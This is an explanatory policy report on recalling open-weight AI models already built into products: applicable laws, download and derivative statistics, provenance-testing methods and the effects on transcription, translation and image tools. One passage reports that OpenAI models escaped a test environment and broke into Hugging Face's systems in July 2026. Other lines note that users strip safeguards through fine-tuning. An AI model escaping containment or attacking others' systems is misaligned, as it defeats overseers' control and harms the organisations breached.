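# Costs of recalling open-weight AI models already built into products and services

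## What does it mean to recall a model that anyone can download?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models from Mistral and DeepSeek, which mostly produce text; Stable Diffusion, which produces images; and OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech. Businesses, public bodies and research groups have built such models into products and services, often without dealing with the developer. A recall is any measure that aims to end or limit the use of a model after its release. The term comes from goods such as cars, whose manufacturers can trace many buyers and repair what they sold. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of users and cannot access their copies.

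Those users hold a file of numbers. During training, software adjusts these numbers, the model's weights, over many examples until the output serves the developer's objective. The weights then determine what the model produces. In a 2024 report on open models, the US telecommunications agency NTIA distinguished two ways of offering a model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests through a web page or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, users have the weights themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that "open-source" traditionally covers the training data and code too, and that many developers of "open" models keep those back. A user who deletes such a model cannot rebuild it and has to find another copy.

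A hosted model is much easier to stop than a downloadable one, as a case from June 2026 shows. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. If the weights had been public, every downloaded copy would have kept running even after Anthropic closed its own service.

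The case for a recall starts from the possibility that developers will not learn to make advanced AI safe in time. Governments might then prohibit further development, and they would have to decide what to do about models already released, which people could keep training and altering. Özcan and colleagues note that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards through further training, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Released models are also improving. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the most advanced models by four to seven months. But Özcan and colleagues consider released models impossible to recall and focus on safety tests before release. NTIA likewise concluded that restrictions work best before the weights are released.

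### From release to product

Whisper is a convenient example because it is small, useful and widely copied. OpenAI published its weights in 2022 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Before then, OpenAI could have delayed the release or given the weights only to vetted researchers. Once the files were public, it could not withdraw access or see who was using them.

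Most developers publish through a distribution site. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. The site can take down a model's page, but people who already have the weights can still pass them on. Some developers do not depend on a site at all. Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which downloaders supply one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Removal from the main sites would still make a model harder for newcomers to find. GitHub, which has an interest in the matter because it runs a large code repository, told NTIA that material posted online is obscure by default and that platforms make it widely available. Removal would also break software that fetches the weights from the site whenever it starts, until its owner pointed it to a saved copy.

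Suppose a small company makes dictation software for doctors. It downloads Whisper and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on recordings full of drug names. This takes far less computing power than the original training and produces a derivative, a new file with different numbers and whatever name the company gives it. Finding such derivatives later is a separate problem. Only the company, or the firm that rents it the hardware, can stop the fine-tuning. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, which is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though its licence forbade military use. Whisper's licence has hardly any conditions to breach.

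Next the company compresses its version so that it can run on an ordinary laptop. It can do this without new data by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, or by pruning, which removes some of the weights. Whisper's largest version has about 1.5 billion weights, and quantizing them from 16 bits each to 4 bits shrinks them from about 3 gigabytes to less than 1 gigabyte.

Compression affects a recall because it changes where a model can run. A very large model needs data-centre hardware, which most users rent, and a cloud provider that recognises a forbidden model can refuse to run it. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to sit in commercial data centres, where legal demands are more likely to reach them. A compressed Whisper can run on a laptop instead. Once the dictation company has installed it on a doctor's laptop, only the company or the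 doctor can stop it. The company would have to send a software update, so if the laptop never goes online, only the doctor can stop the model.

Many users choose self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware they own or rent, because nobody else can interfere. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, after OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into its systems. It first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, Uren reports, but their safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. It says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, Z.ai was not involved and could not have stopped the work.

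### Three measures and three scopes

Delisting is the mildest form of recall. Distribution sites remove the model, but people can keep the copies they have already downloaded. Only a handful of companies have to act.

A freeze lets existing copies run but forbids further training, modification or new deployment. It binds everyone who holds the weights, and how severe it is depends on what the rule counts as new deployment. A hospital that runs a model on one server could carry on for years. The dictation company is worse off, because every sale puts a copy on another laptop. Converting the weights to suit a new type of processor would presumably count as modification, so a freeze would become more restrictive as old machines wore out.

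The most severe measure, a purge, requires users to stop running the model and delete their copies. To be effective, it has to include backups and derivatives. Inspectors can in principle check a data centre for compliance, but they cannot check every private laptop.

How disruptive any of these measures is also depends on which models it covers. The narrowest scope is one supplier's models, and governments have already taken measures of this kind for security reasons, for instance by ordering DeepSeek off official devices. A wider scope covers all open-weight models above some level of capability. The widest covers all general-purpose models, including hosted ones. As the scope widens, users have fewer permitted substitutes, meaning lawful models or other tools that can do the same job. A company that loses one supplier's model can switch to another open-weight model. If the measure covers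 every capable open-weight model, the company may have to send its customers' recordings to a hosted service. A recall of all general-purpose models would rule out most hosted services too.

A recall limited to models above a certain capability needs a threshold, but capability is hard to measure directly. Regulators have instead used training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model and is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The choice of threshold matters a good deal because models vary widely in size. Some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others.

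Whisper would probably fall outside the two wider scopes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative test: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. One of their examples is a model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. It meets both criteria, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, and another legislature could define the term differently. Under the Commission's reading, a recall of every general-purpose model would not cover Whisper, but it would cover any general-purpose model the company had attached to it, such as a language model that turns the transcript into a summary for the patient's file.

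The table sets out what each combination would require of the dictation company.

| Scope | Delisting | Freeze | Purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier (here OpenAI) | Keep a private copy of Whisper. The product continues. | Serve existing customers. No training on new drug names, no new installations. | Delete the original, the fine-tuned version and the backups, remove the model from customers' laptops, and move to another supplier's model. |
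| Open-weight models above a capability line | Nothing, if Whisper falls below the line. Otherwise keep a private copy. | Nothing below the line. Above it, the same limits as for a single supplier. | Nothing below the line. Above it, delete all copies and use a hosted service or a weaker open-weight model. |
| All general-purpose models | Whisper stays available. Keep a private copy of the language model that writes summaries. | Whisper stays free to change. The summary feature works for existing customers only. | Whisper stays. Delete the language model and drop the summaries, since hosted general-purpose models are gone too. |

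### The laws that could order a recall

Of these instruments, only the European Union's expressly provides for the recall of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that providers restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The power has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives that date for the start of enforcement on general-purpose models. The amended application clause in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* also sets that date as the general rule, with no exception for the chapter that contains Article 93.

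Recall comes at the end of the EU's enforcement process. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, and only then request measures, the most extreme of which is recall. Before requesting measures, the office may open a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding instead. Providers that do not comply with requests can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that informal compliance talks are its first tool of choice and that it reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

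Article 93 is hard to apply to open weights because it addresses the provider, who no longer controls the copies. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page cover AI systems, not models, but they show what "withdrawal" and "recall" mean in the Act. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, which is close to delisting. Recall aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it, which is close to a purge. The Act has no term that matches a freeze. The provider of an open-weight model could comply with a withdrawal by deleting its own uploads and asking distribution sites to do the same. It could announce a recall but could not carry it out on other people's machines.

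Article 93 would also not apply to many of the companies that alter models. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's analysis, the Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider in its own right only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is over 3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model built from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations, so for now the Commission would struggle to base a request on non-compliance for many of the models in older products.

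The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. Its powers concern foreign suppliers, which in practice means Chinese ones. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* names the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations, among the options the Trump administration has weighed. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a licence. That seems too strong, because the list is an export control, which requires a licence to send American goods, software or technology to the listed organisation. A listing would hurt a Chinese developer that needs American chips, but would not by itself oblige an American company to delete weights it had downloaded.

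Supply-chain restrictions could go further. They rest on a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, and the order defines transactions to include use. This is the closest American option to a purge. In 2025 the administration also considered an order that would have allowed American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That order would have worked through cloud providers and would not have affected a model running on a laptop.

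In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were options, after the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale distillation, meaning training its models on the output of American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter, reports that no listing had followed by mid-October and describes a policy of technical defences, procurement bans and support for American open-weight models. A procurement ban applies to government purchases and does not restrict private use.

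A blunter proposal reached Congress in January 2025, when Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. On a broad reading, the ban would have covered downloading DeepSeek's weights. The bill did not become law, and Congress would still have needed a separate rule for copies already in the country. The same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of certain closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts, excluded models whose weights had been published. An analysis at Just Security argues that export controls are poorly suited to open models because developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end the open access that defines such models, and because the controls would do little about domestic misuse. An American order might also face a constitutional objection, because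 it is unclear whether weights count as speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

China could restrict the supply of new models at the source. On 24 July 2026, Uren wrote of emerging reports that Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Uren suggested that a government so attentive to public order would not long tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards. The reports are second-hand and concern models not yet published. If Beijing imposed the controls, foreign users of Qwen or DeepSeek would keep the versions they had but might not get new ones.

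The newest American policy instrument does not restrict models that have already been released. In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed at the meetings, reported that the framework covers only closed models and states that it should not be read as restricting open models after release. The government has not published the text, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed the framework's coverage as unknown. The exemption may not last, since officials told the industry that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) added that exempt models could face review if their capabilities jumped. Because such a review would take place before release, this kind of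 extension would slow the release of new open-weight models but would not affect copies already in products.

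## How many products run on open-weight models, and could they be found?

Nobody knows how many products run on open-weight models. No register lists these products, and a company that builds an open model into its software rarely has to tell anyone. Researchers instead estimate use from downloads, the number of modified versions people publish, the amount of text the models process on services that report it, and business surveys. Use is clearly large and growing, but estimates of its size vary widely and tend to miss private copies, which are also the hardest to recall.

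### Downloads

Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). Most of them hardly matter for a recall because they are rarely downloaded. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* cites figures showing that 1.5 percent of the site's repositories, the folders that hold a model's files, accounted for 99.2 percent of downloads. That is about 44,000 of the 2.96 million repositories on the site in August.

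Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from software. Some programs fetch a model again each time they start, and developers' automated tests may do so after every change to the code. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns passages of text into lists of numbers so that a search tool can compare their meaning, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 7 million a day for a model that is several years old, and few of those downloads can come from new users.

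Download totals are much smaller when repeat requests are removed. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove them and counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* used the site's public data and counted 36.5 billion downloads by October 2025 for just fifty accounts. The second total is more than sixteen times the first, although it covers less than a tenth as many models.

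Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand point out that a company that saves one copy and runs it on a thousand servers may count once. Cloud providers may also keep their own copy for all their customers. The count omits downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope. It is therefore too high for small models that programs fetch constantly, and probably too low for models in established, large-scale use.

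Even Hugging Face's own reports are hard to reconcile. In March, Hugging Face (2026) wrote that about half of its models had fewer than 200 total downloads. In August it reported 85.6 percent. A model's total downloads cannot fall, and the site added far too few models between the two reports to explain the increase, so Hugging Face must have counted differently each time.

Which developers appear to lead also depends on which models are counted. Among Hugging Face models with a declared size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83 percent of all-time downloads. Lambert and Brand exclude models that don't generate text, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and track about 1,500 prominent language models. These were downloaded 2.04 billion times between November 2023 and March 2026. Chinese developers' models accounted for 56 percent of those downloads, American ones for 35 percent and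 European ones for 8 percent. Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

Hugging Face's March report puts China's share of the past year's downloads at 41 percent across all types of model. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which draws on *Economies of Open Intelligence*, puts China's share for popular new models in 2025 at 44.2 percent, compared with 27.9 percent for the United States and 13.9 percent for users with no affiliation. A recall of Chinese models alone would therefore affect roughly half of current downloads.

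Developers claim more downloads than Hugging Face's data show. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's claim that its models passed 3 billion downloads in six months. According to theCUBE Research, Hugging Face's data show about 2 billion over seven months. Alibaba's total may include downloads from other sites, but it cannot be compared with Hugging Face's counts for Google and Meta, even though the article's headline does so.

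### Derivatives

For a recall, derivatives are a more useful measure than downloads, because each one is a separate file that somebody has to identify. Qwen has the most. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026 and, according to Constellation Research, 151,448 in August, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) reports more than 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that rate. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 across all sites. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives on Hugging Face in August.

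Many of these are only conversions. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, mentions 28,531 repositories of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them. Lambert and Brand exclude such conversions and anything with five or fewer downloads, and still find that 69 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 descended from Qwen.

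All of these figures depend on uploaders naming the parent model and on the rules for counting. Hugging Face's March total for Qwen rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. None of the totals includes derivatives that companies keep private, such as the dictation company's version of Whisper.

### Traffic and surveys

Some services measure use directly by counting tokens, the words or parts of words in which language models process text and for which providers charge. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* counts the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that forwards developers' requests to companies that host the models. Open-weight models' share of those tokens rose from 26.8 to 71.7 percent in a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026), an AI-written summary of an announcement by the two companies. On a similar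 service run by Vercel, which hosts web applications, the share was 56 percent in August 2026, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Two months earlier it had been nearly a third, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, but that figure is a share of requests rather than tokens and may not be comparable.

These shares cover only developers who use a routing service, often because it lets them switch to a cheaper model. They leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run Qwen on their own servers. OpenRouter's figures have also just become harder to compare over time, because on 16 November 2026 Hugging Face began sending its own language-model requests through OpenRouter (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*). Hugging Face's service exists to run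 open-weight models, so the open-weight share may rise even if no developer changes model.

OpenRouter is also small compared with the companies that host open-weight models for businesses. It handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. The hosting company Fireworks says it serves more than 40 trillion a day on models its customers have customised, which is only part of its business. Lambert (2026) relays that figure in *How big is the open model economy today?* and calls all current measures of adoption "incredibly imprecise".

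Traffic shows what developers are using now and can miss older products. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later. OpenRouter gave them data on only the top ten models for each month, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Over much of the same period, people still based about a tenth of new derivatives on Llama.

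Surveys of businesses give very different answers depending on what they ask. McKinsey, Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation (2025) surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and developers for *Open Source Technology in the Age of AI*, and more than half said their organisations used open-source AI models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked about workloads in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* and found that only 13 percent ran on open-source models, down from 19 percent six months earlier. Both results can be right, because the first survey counts an organisation as a user even if only one team is trying out one model. Both surveys predate the growth of 2026.

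Figures for the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have a similar weakness. Hugging Face wrote in March that over 30 percent of them had verified accounts on its site, and half were later reported to have deployed models there. Neither figure comes from a survey, and an account may belong to a research team with no product.

By these measures, open-weight models' share of AI use ranges from about an eighth among the businesses Menlo surveyed in 2025 to nearly three quarters among OpenRouter's customers in 2026. The share across all businesses today is probably well below the OpenRouter figure, since so many buy directly from closed providers. The number of models that matter is easier to estimate, because about 44,000 repositories account for almost all downloads from the main site. These figures cannot be used to calculate the number of products, because one model may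 be in thousands of products and one product may contain several models.

### Dependencies that nobody declares

Many companies could not tell whether a recall applied to them. Some use an open-weight model because it is the default in a software tool. The search database Chroma, for example, uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 unless the developer picks another model, so a developer can add a model to a product without deciding to.

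Other companies get the model through a supplier. A clinic might buy dictation software from a company that pays a second company for summaries, and the second company might rent a fine-tuned Qwen from a host such as Fireworks. The clinic has a contract only with the first company, and licences do little to help it identify the model. The MIT and Apache licences, which cover Whisper and many Qwen models, require anyone who passes on a copy to include the copyright notice. An online service sends its customers text without giving them a copy of the model, so they receive no notice.

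A model may also be renamed and presented as another country's. Sharma (2026) recounts in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the system Malaysia announced as sovereign AI in 2025 was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day. Southeast Asia's main regional models use a mix of American and Chinese base models, which Sharma regards as a deliberate hedge. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight releases with more than 100 billion weights are built on Chinese models. A buyer who picks an American model to avoid a Chinese supplier could therefore still be covered by a recall of Chinese models and their derivatives, while appearing in the download figures as a user of American AI.

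Merging makes a model's descent even harder to describe. A merged model combines the weights of two or more others, for instance by averaging them, so it has several parents and is identical to none of them. Some developers also have reasons to keep quiet about their models. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a submission by a European think tank, notes that thousands of versions with their safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face. Those versions are public, but someone who feared a recall could share the same files privately.

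The hardest derivatives to trace are models trained on another model's output. They may contain none of the other model's weights, and only the training data would reveal the connection. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none published a full account of its data.

### Methods for finding a model

The simplest method is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single weight changes it. An administrator could scan a company's machines and compare the hashes of large files with a list of hashes for known models. This finds an exact copy under any name, with practically no false alarms. It misses a private fine-tune, and it finds a compressed copy only if the list includes that particular conversion. For Qwen, the list would need to cover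 the files in all 28,531 GGUF repositories, as well as those in other formats.

Hugging Face also lets people who upload altered models name the parent model in a tag, and researchers can follow these tags from child to parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used the site's metadata to build family trees from about 2 million models. It found that model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, tend to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatic text. The models furthest from the original therefore tend to be the least documented. Creation dates are also of limited help, because Hugging Face gives every model uploaded before early March 2022 the same one.

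A company can also keep an inventory called a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. A clinic could in principle ask each supplier for such a list and search it for Qwen, but the tools that compile these lists work mainly from the code libraries a program declares. Programs often fetch a model as a file at startup or send text to it at a web address, so somebody has to add the model to the list by hand. A supplier that rents a model under the host's brand name may not know which model it was built from, and so can't list that original model.

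When the records are missing or wrong, an investigator can test the models themselves. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by comparing two models' weights. Training starts from random weights, and the units in each layer have no natural order. So if two models started from separate random weights, unit 50 in one should resemble unit 50 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The researchers shuffle the units many times and check whether the original order matches better than the shuffled ones. If it does, the two models almost certainly share an origin. The researchers tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

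Someone could hide a model's origin from this version of the test by reordering the units, which does not change the model's output. The researchers therefore designed a second test that first matches the corresponding units. It still detects the relationship after reordering, and even after someone has retrained individual layers from scratch. Both tests require the weights, so an investigator can use them on a model taken from a laptop but not on one that runs on an uncooperative company's server. They detect a shared starting point, so they should not detect a model that someone trained from scratch on another model's output.

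*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that identifies derivatives from model output alone. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its supposed parent and a group of unrelated models, and records which token each produces next. If the suspect's tokens match the parent's significantly more often than they match those of any unrelated model, the test flags the suspect as a derivative. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion weights, 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives, and it flagged 80 to 90 percent of the derivatives present.

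The results would look worse in a search of the whole market, where derivatives of any one model are rarer. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 products, of which 100 contain a recalled model, and the test flags 85 of those and 1 percent of the rest. They would have 85 correct detections and 99 false alarms. Those results would be usable if inspectors followed up each one by asking for the weights, but they would be a poor basis for ordering a company to delete its product. Many models in real products are also larger than any in these collections, and products seldom return a model's raw output because they add their own instructions and filters.

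### From Qwen to a doctor's laptop

The dictation company's summary feature could easily contain a model with a complicated history. The model and the steps up to Ollama in the table are real, but the company and the clinic are invented.

| Step | What happens | What an investigator can still find | Where the record breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Alibaba publishes Qwen2.5-Math-7B. | Name, developer, model card and file hashes. | It is complete. |
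| Fine-tune | DeepSeek trains it on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model and publishes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. | DeepSeek names the Qwen parent on the model card. | The hashes no longer match Alibaba's. |
| Compressed copy | Other people convert it to GGUF, at about 4 bits per weight. | A tag, if the uploader adds one. The file itself normally lists "qwen2" as its architecture. | The hash changes again, and neither developer has a record of the copy. |
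| Repackaging | Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, offers a version as "deepseek-r1:7b". | A description on Ollama's website. | The name that other software uses no longer includes "Qwen". |
| App | The dictation company puts the file in its installer and calls it "summary.bin". | A matching hash, for anyone who has the file and the right list. | There is no public record. |
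| Customer | A clinic buys the software through a reseller. | An invoice for dictation software. | The clinic does not know that it has a language model. |

A recall of either Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models would presumably cover this file, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Alibaba's weights. But a clinic that searched its purchasing records for either name would find nothing. An inspector with access to the laptop could identify the file by its hash within minutes, unless the company had altered it. If the company had fine-tuned the model on its own medical notes, the hash would match nothing, and the inspector would have to compare the weights with Qwen's. If the company then moved the feature to its own server, the clinic would have no file to inspect, and only the company or its hosting provider could supply the weights.

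## What would stop working for businesses and their customers?

After a recall, products would stop working at different times. A feature that runs on a company's servers would disappear for all its customers as soon as the company complied, while one on a customer's laptop would last until somebody deleted or updated it. How much people lost would depend on the substitutes available. Many programmers would switch to a better but more expensive model, while some disabled people might find nothing that works for them.

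### Speech transcription

Nabla sells software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2024) reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Days later, Nabla (2024) gave higher figures of 45,000 clinicians and 85 organisations. Nabla said it had trained Whisper further on 7,000 hours of recorded consultations. A second stage extracts facts from the transcript, and a language model checks each fact before it goes into the note.

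The extra training was meant to reduce Whisper's known tendency to invent text, often during pauses or background noise. OpenAI advises against using Whisper where decisions depend on accuracy. In 2024 Allison Koenecke, Mona Sloane and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 percent of the recordings they ran through it. That October, Nabla (2024) reported running its own model on 187 of the study's recordings in which Whisper had invented text, and reviewers found no invented text in the results. This suggests that a clinic would lose some protection against invented text if it went back to an ordinary speech model. The test is weak evidence of how often Nabla's model fails in general, though, because a model that invented text at random in 1 percent of recordings would still have about a 15 percent chance of inventing none in 187.

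On the day of a purge, the doctor would have to write the note without a draft. Nabla keeps recordings only if the clinician opts in, so it could not fill in most of the missing notes later. If the recall covered only OpenAI's models, Nabla could use its 7,000 hours of audio to train another open speech model, such as Nvidia's Parakeet, although it says building the first version took three years. In the meantime, a clinic could switch to a hosted competitor such as Microsoft's Dragon Copilot.

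A recall of all general-purpose models would probably remove the language model that Nabla uses to check facts, but not its speech model. Nabla says raw transcripts never go into patient records, so without the language model it would have to redesign the product to have people check the facts.

Captions raise fewer problems of this kind because a speech model can produce them alone. In August 2024 the BBC began a three-month trial of Whisper subtitles in BBC Sounds, its radio and podcast app. The app's head of product, quoted in Radio World, called captioning its 27,000 hours of monthly output by hand "prohibitively expensive". If each hour of speech takes five hours to caption, the work would need about 900 full-time captioners, or somewhat fewer because part of the output is music. The BBC's engineers told Raconteur that Whisper could run at scale and that its transcripts were much better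 than those of earlier systems. Because the weights were free to use, the engineers could also combine Whisper with the BBC's own speech technology and add features such as telling speakers apart.

A purge would leave finished subtitles in place, since they are text files and contain no weights. New programmes would appear without subtitles until the BBC had installed another speech model. Call centres could transcribe recorded calls later with a different model, but any tool that prompts staff during a live call would stop working.

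A substitute that is equally accurate on average can still be worse for particular speakers. In OpenAI's tests, Whisper got only a few percent of words wrong in Spanish and English, but more than half in some languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Burmese. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five hosted systems, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and found that on average they got 35 percent of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 percent for white ones. Those figures are old, but a broadcaster or clinic replacing Whisper would still need to test the candidates on recordings of its own speakers.

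### Translation

In January 2025, VideoLAN, the non-profit that develops the free media player VLC, demonstrated automatic subtitles generated with an open model. According to OMG! Ubuntu (2025), the feature can translate into more than 100 languages, show two at once and save the subtitles to a file. It runs entirely on the viewer's computer, so VideoLAN would not have to pay for servers or collect anyone's audio. 9to5Mac adds that VideoLAN had earlier worked on a plug-in that used Whisper. Whisper translates speech only into English, so translating into other languages requires a second model.

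A year later VideoLAN was still presenting the subtitle generator at a conference as its latest work, so a purge at that point would mostly have deprived viewers of a feature they had not yet received. Similar products are already on sale, such as Whisper UI, a program in the Microsoft Store that transcribes recordings and translates the subtitles with a language model, all offline. After a purge, its users would have to upload their recordings to a hosted service.

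Since 2023, Mozilla's Firefox browser has translated web pages on the user's own device, using small models whose weights Mozilla publishes. The models run locally so that users don't have to reveal what they are reading to a translation service. If Firefox lost these models, pages would stay in their original language. Users could paste the text into Google Translate or DeepL, but they would lose that privacy.

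Most recalls would probably not affect Firefox. Its models are far too small to cross a plausible capability threshold, and they should not count as general-purpose because they do only one thing. Only a recall aimed at Mozilla would affect them. Travellers without a signal would also lose little, because they can download languages for offline use in Apple's and Google's translation apps. Those companies keep the weights closed, so a recall of open-weight models would not apply to them.

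### Assistants on phones and in the home

Apple and Google also supply the on-device models behind the assistants on most phones. These models are closed as well, so a recall of open-weight models would leave them running. If a recall covered all general-purpose models, the two companies could remove theirs through a system update, and phone owners would lose features such as notification summaries and suggested replies.

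Open models matter more to people who build their own systems. Home Assistant, for example, is a free program that controls lights, heating and other devices from a small computer in the owner's home. It can transcribe voice commands locally with Whisper, and the owner can connect a language model through Ollama to handle requests in ordinary speech. This way, recordings stay in the house and the lights still respond when the internet connection fails.

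After a purge, Home Assistant's wall switches and app would work as before. Owners could keep some voice control, because the project offers a simpler speech engine that recognises a fixed list of commands. It would understand "turn off the kitchen light" but might not understand "it's too bright in here". The simpler engine would be lawful under all three scopes, unless a recall named its developer.

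Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes larger claims for local models. Sending data to the cloud and back takes a few tens of milliseconds, which the article considers too long for navigating an electric car or a search-and-rescue drone, and the connection may fail. Both points are sound, but the article names no car or drone that uses an open-weight model, and a carmaker could install a licensed closed model instead. The argument is therefore stronger against banning local models than against recalling open ones.

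### Image generation

In 2022, the design site Canva launched a tool that used Stable Diffusion to turn written descriptions into pictures. The open weights spared Canva the work of training an image model. If the model were recalled, a site like this could switch to another fairly easily because customers see only a text box and a button, though they might notice that the pictures looked different. Canva has since bought Leonardo.ai, which develops its own image models, and Adobe sells a closed alternative, Firefly.

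Artists who run the model themselves would lose more. Krita, a free painting program, has a popular plug-in that runs Stable Diffusion or its successor Flux on the artist's own graphics card. The artist can sketch a pose and have the model fill in the figure, or have it repaint one part of a picture. Many artists also use small add-on files that teach the model a particular character or style. An add-on stores changes to one model's weights, so it is useless without that model. A comic artist halfway through a book could keep the finished pages but might struggle to produce the same character again. A hosted generator may accept reference pictures, but it cannot load the artist's add-on, and its provider decides which subjects it will draw.

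Stable Diffusion's first version might fall outside even the widest recall. Its developers reported about 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 processors. At ordinary efficiency, that is 5 to 8 × 10^22 operations, just under the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 for a general-purpose model. Larger successors probably exceed it. If those were recalled, artists could go back to the 2022 model, which produces noticeably worse hands, faces and lettering.

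### Coding tools and customer service

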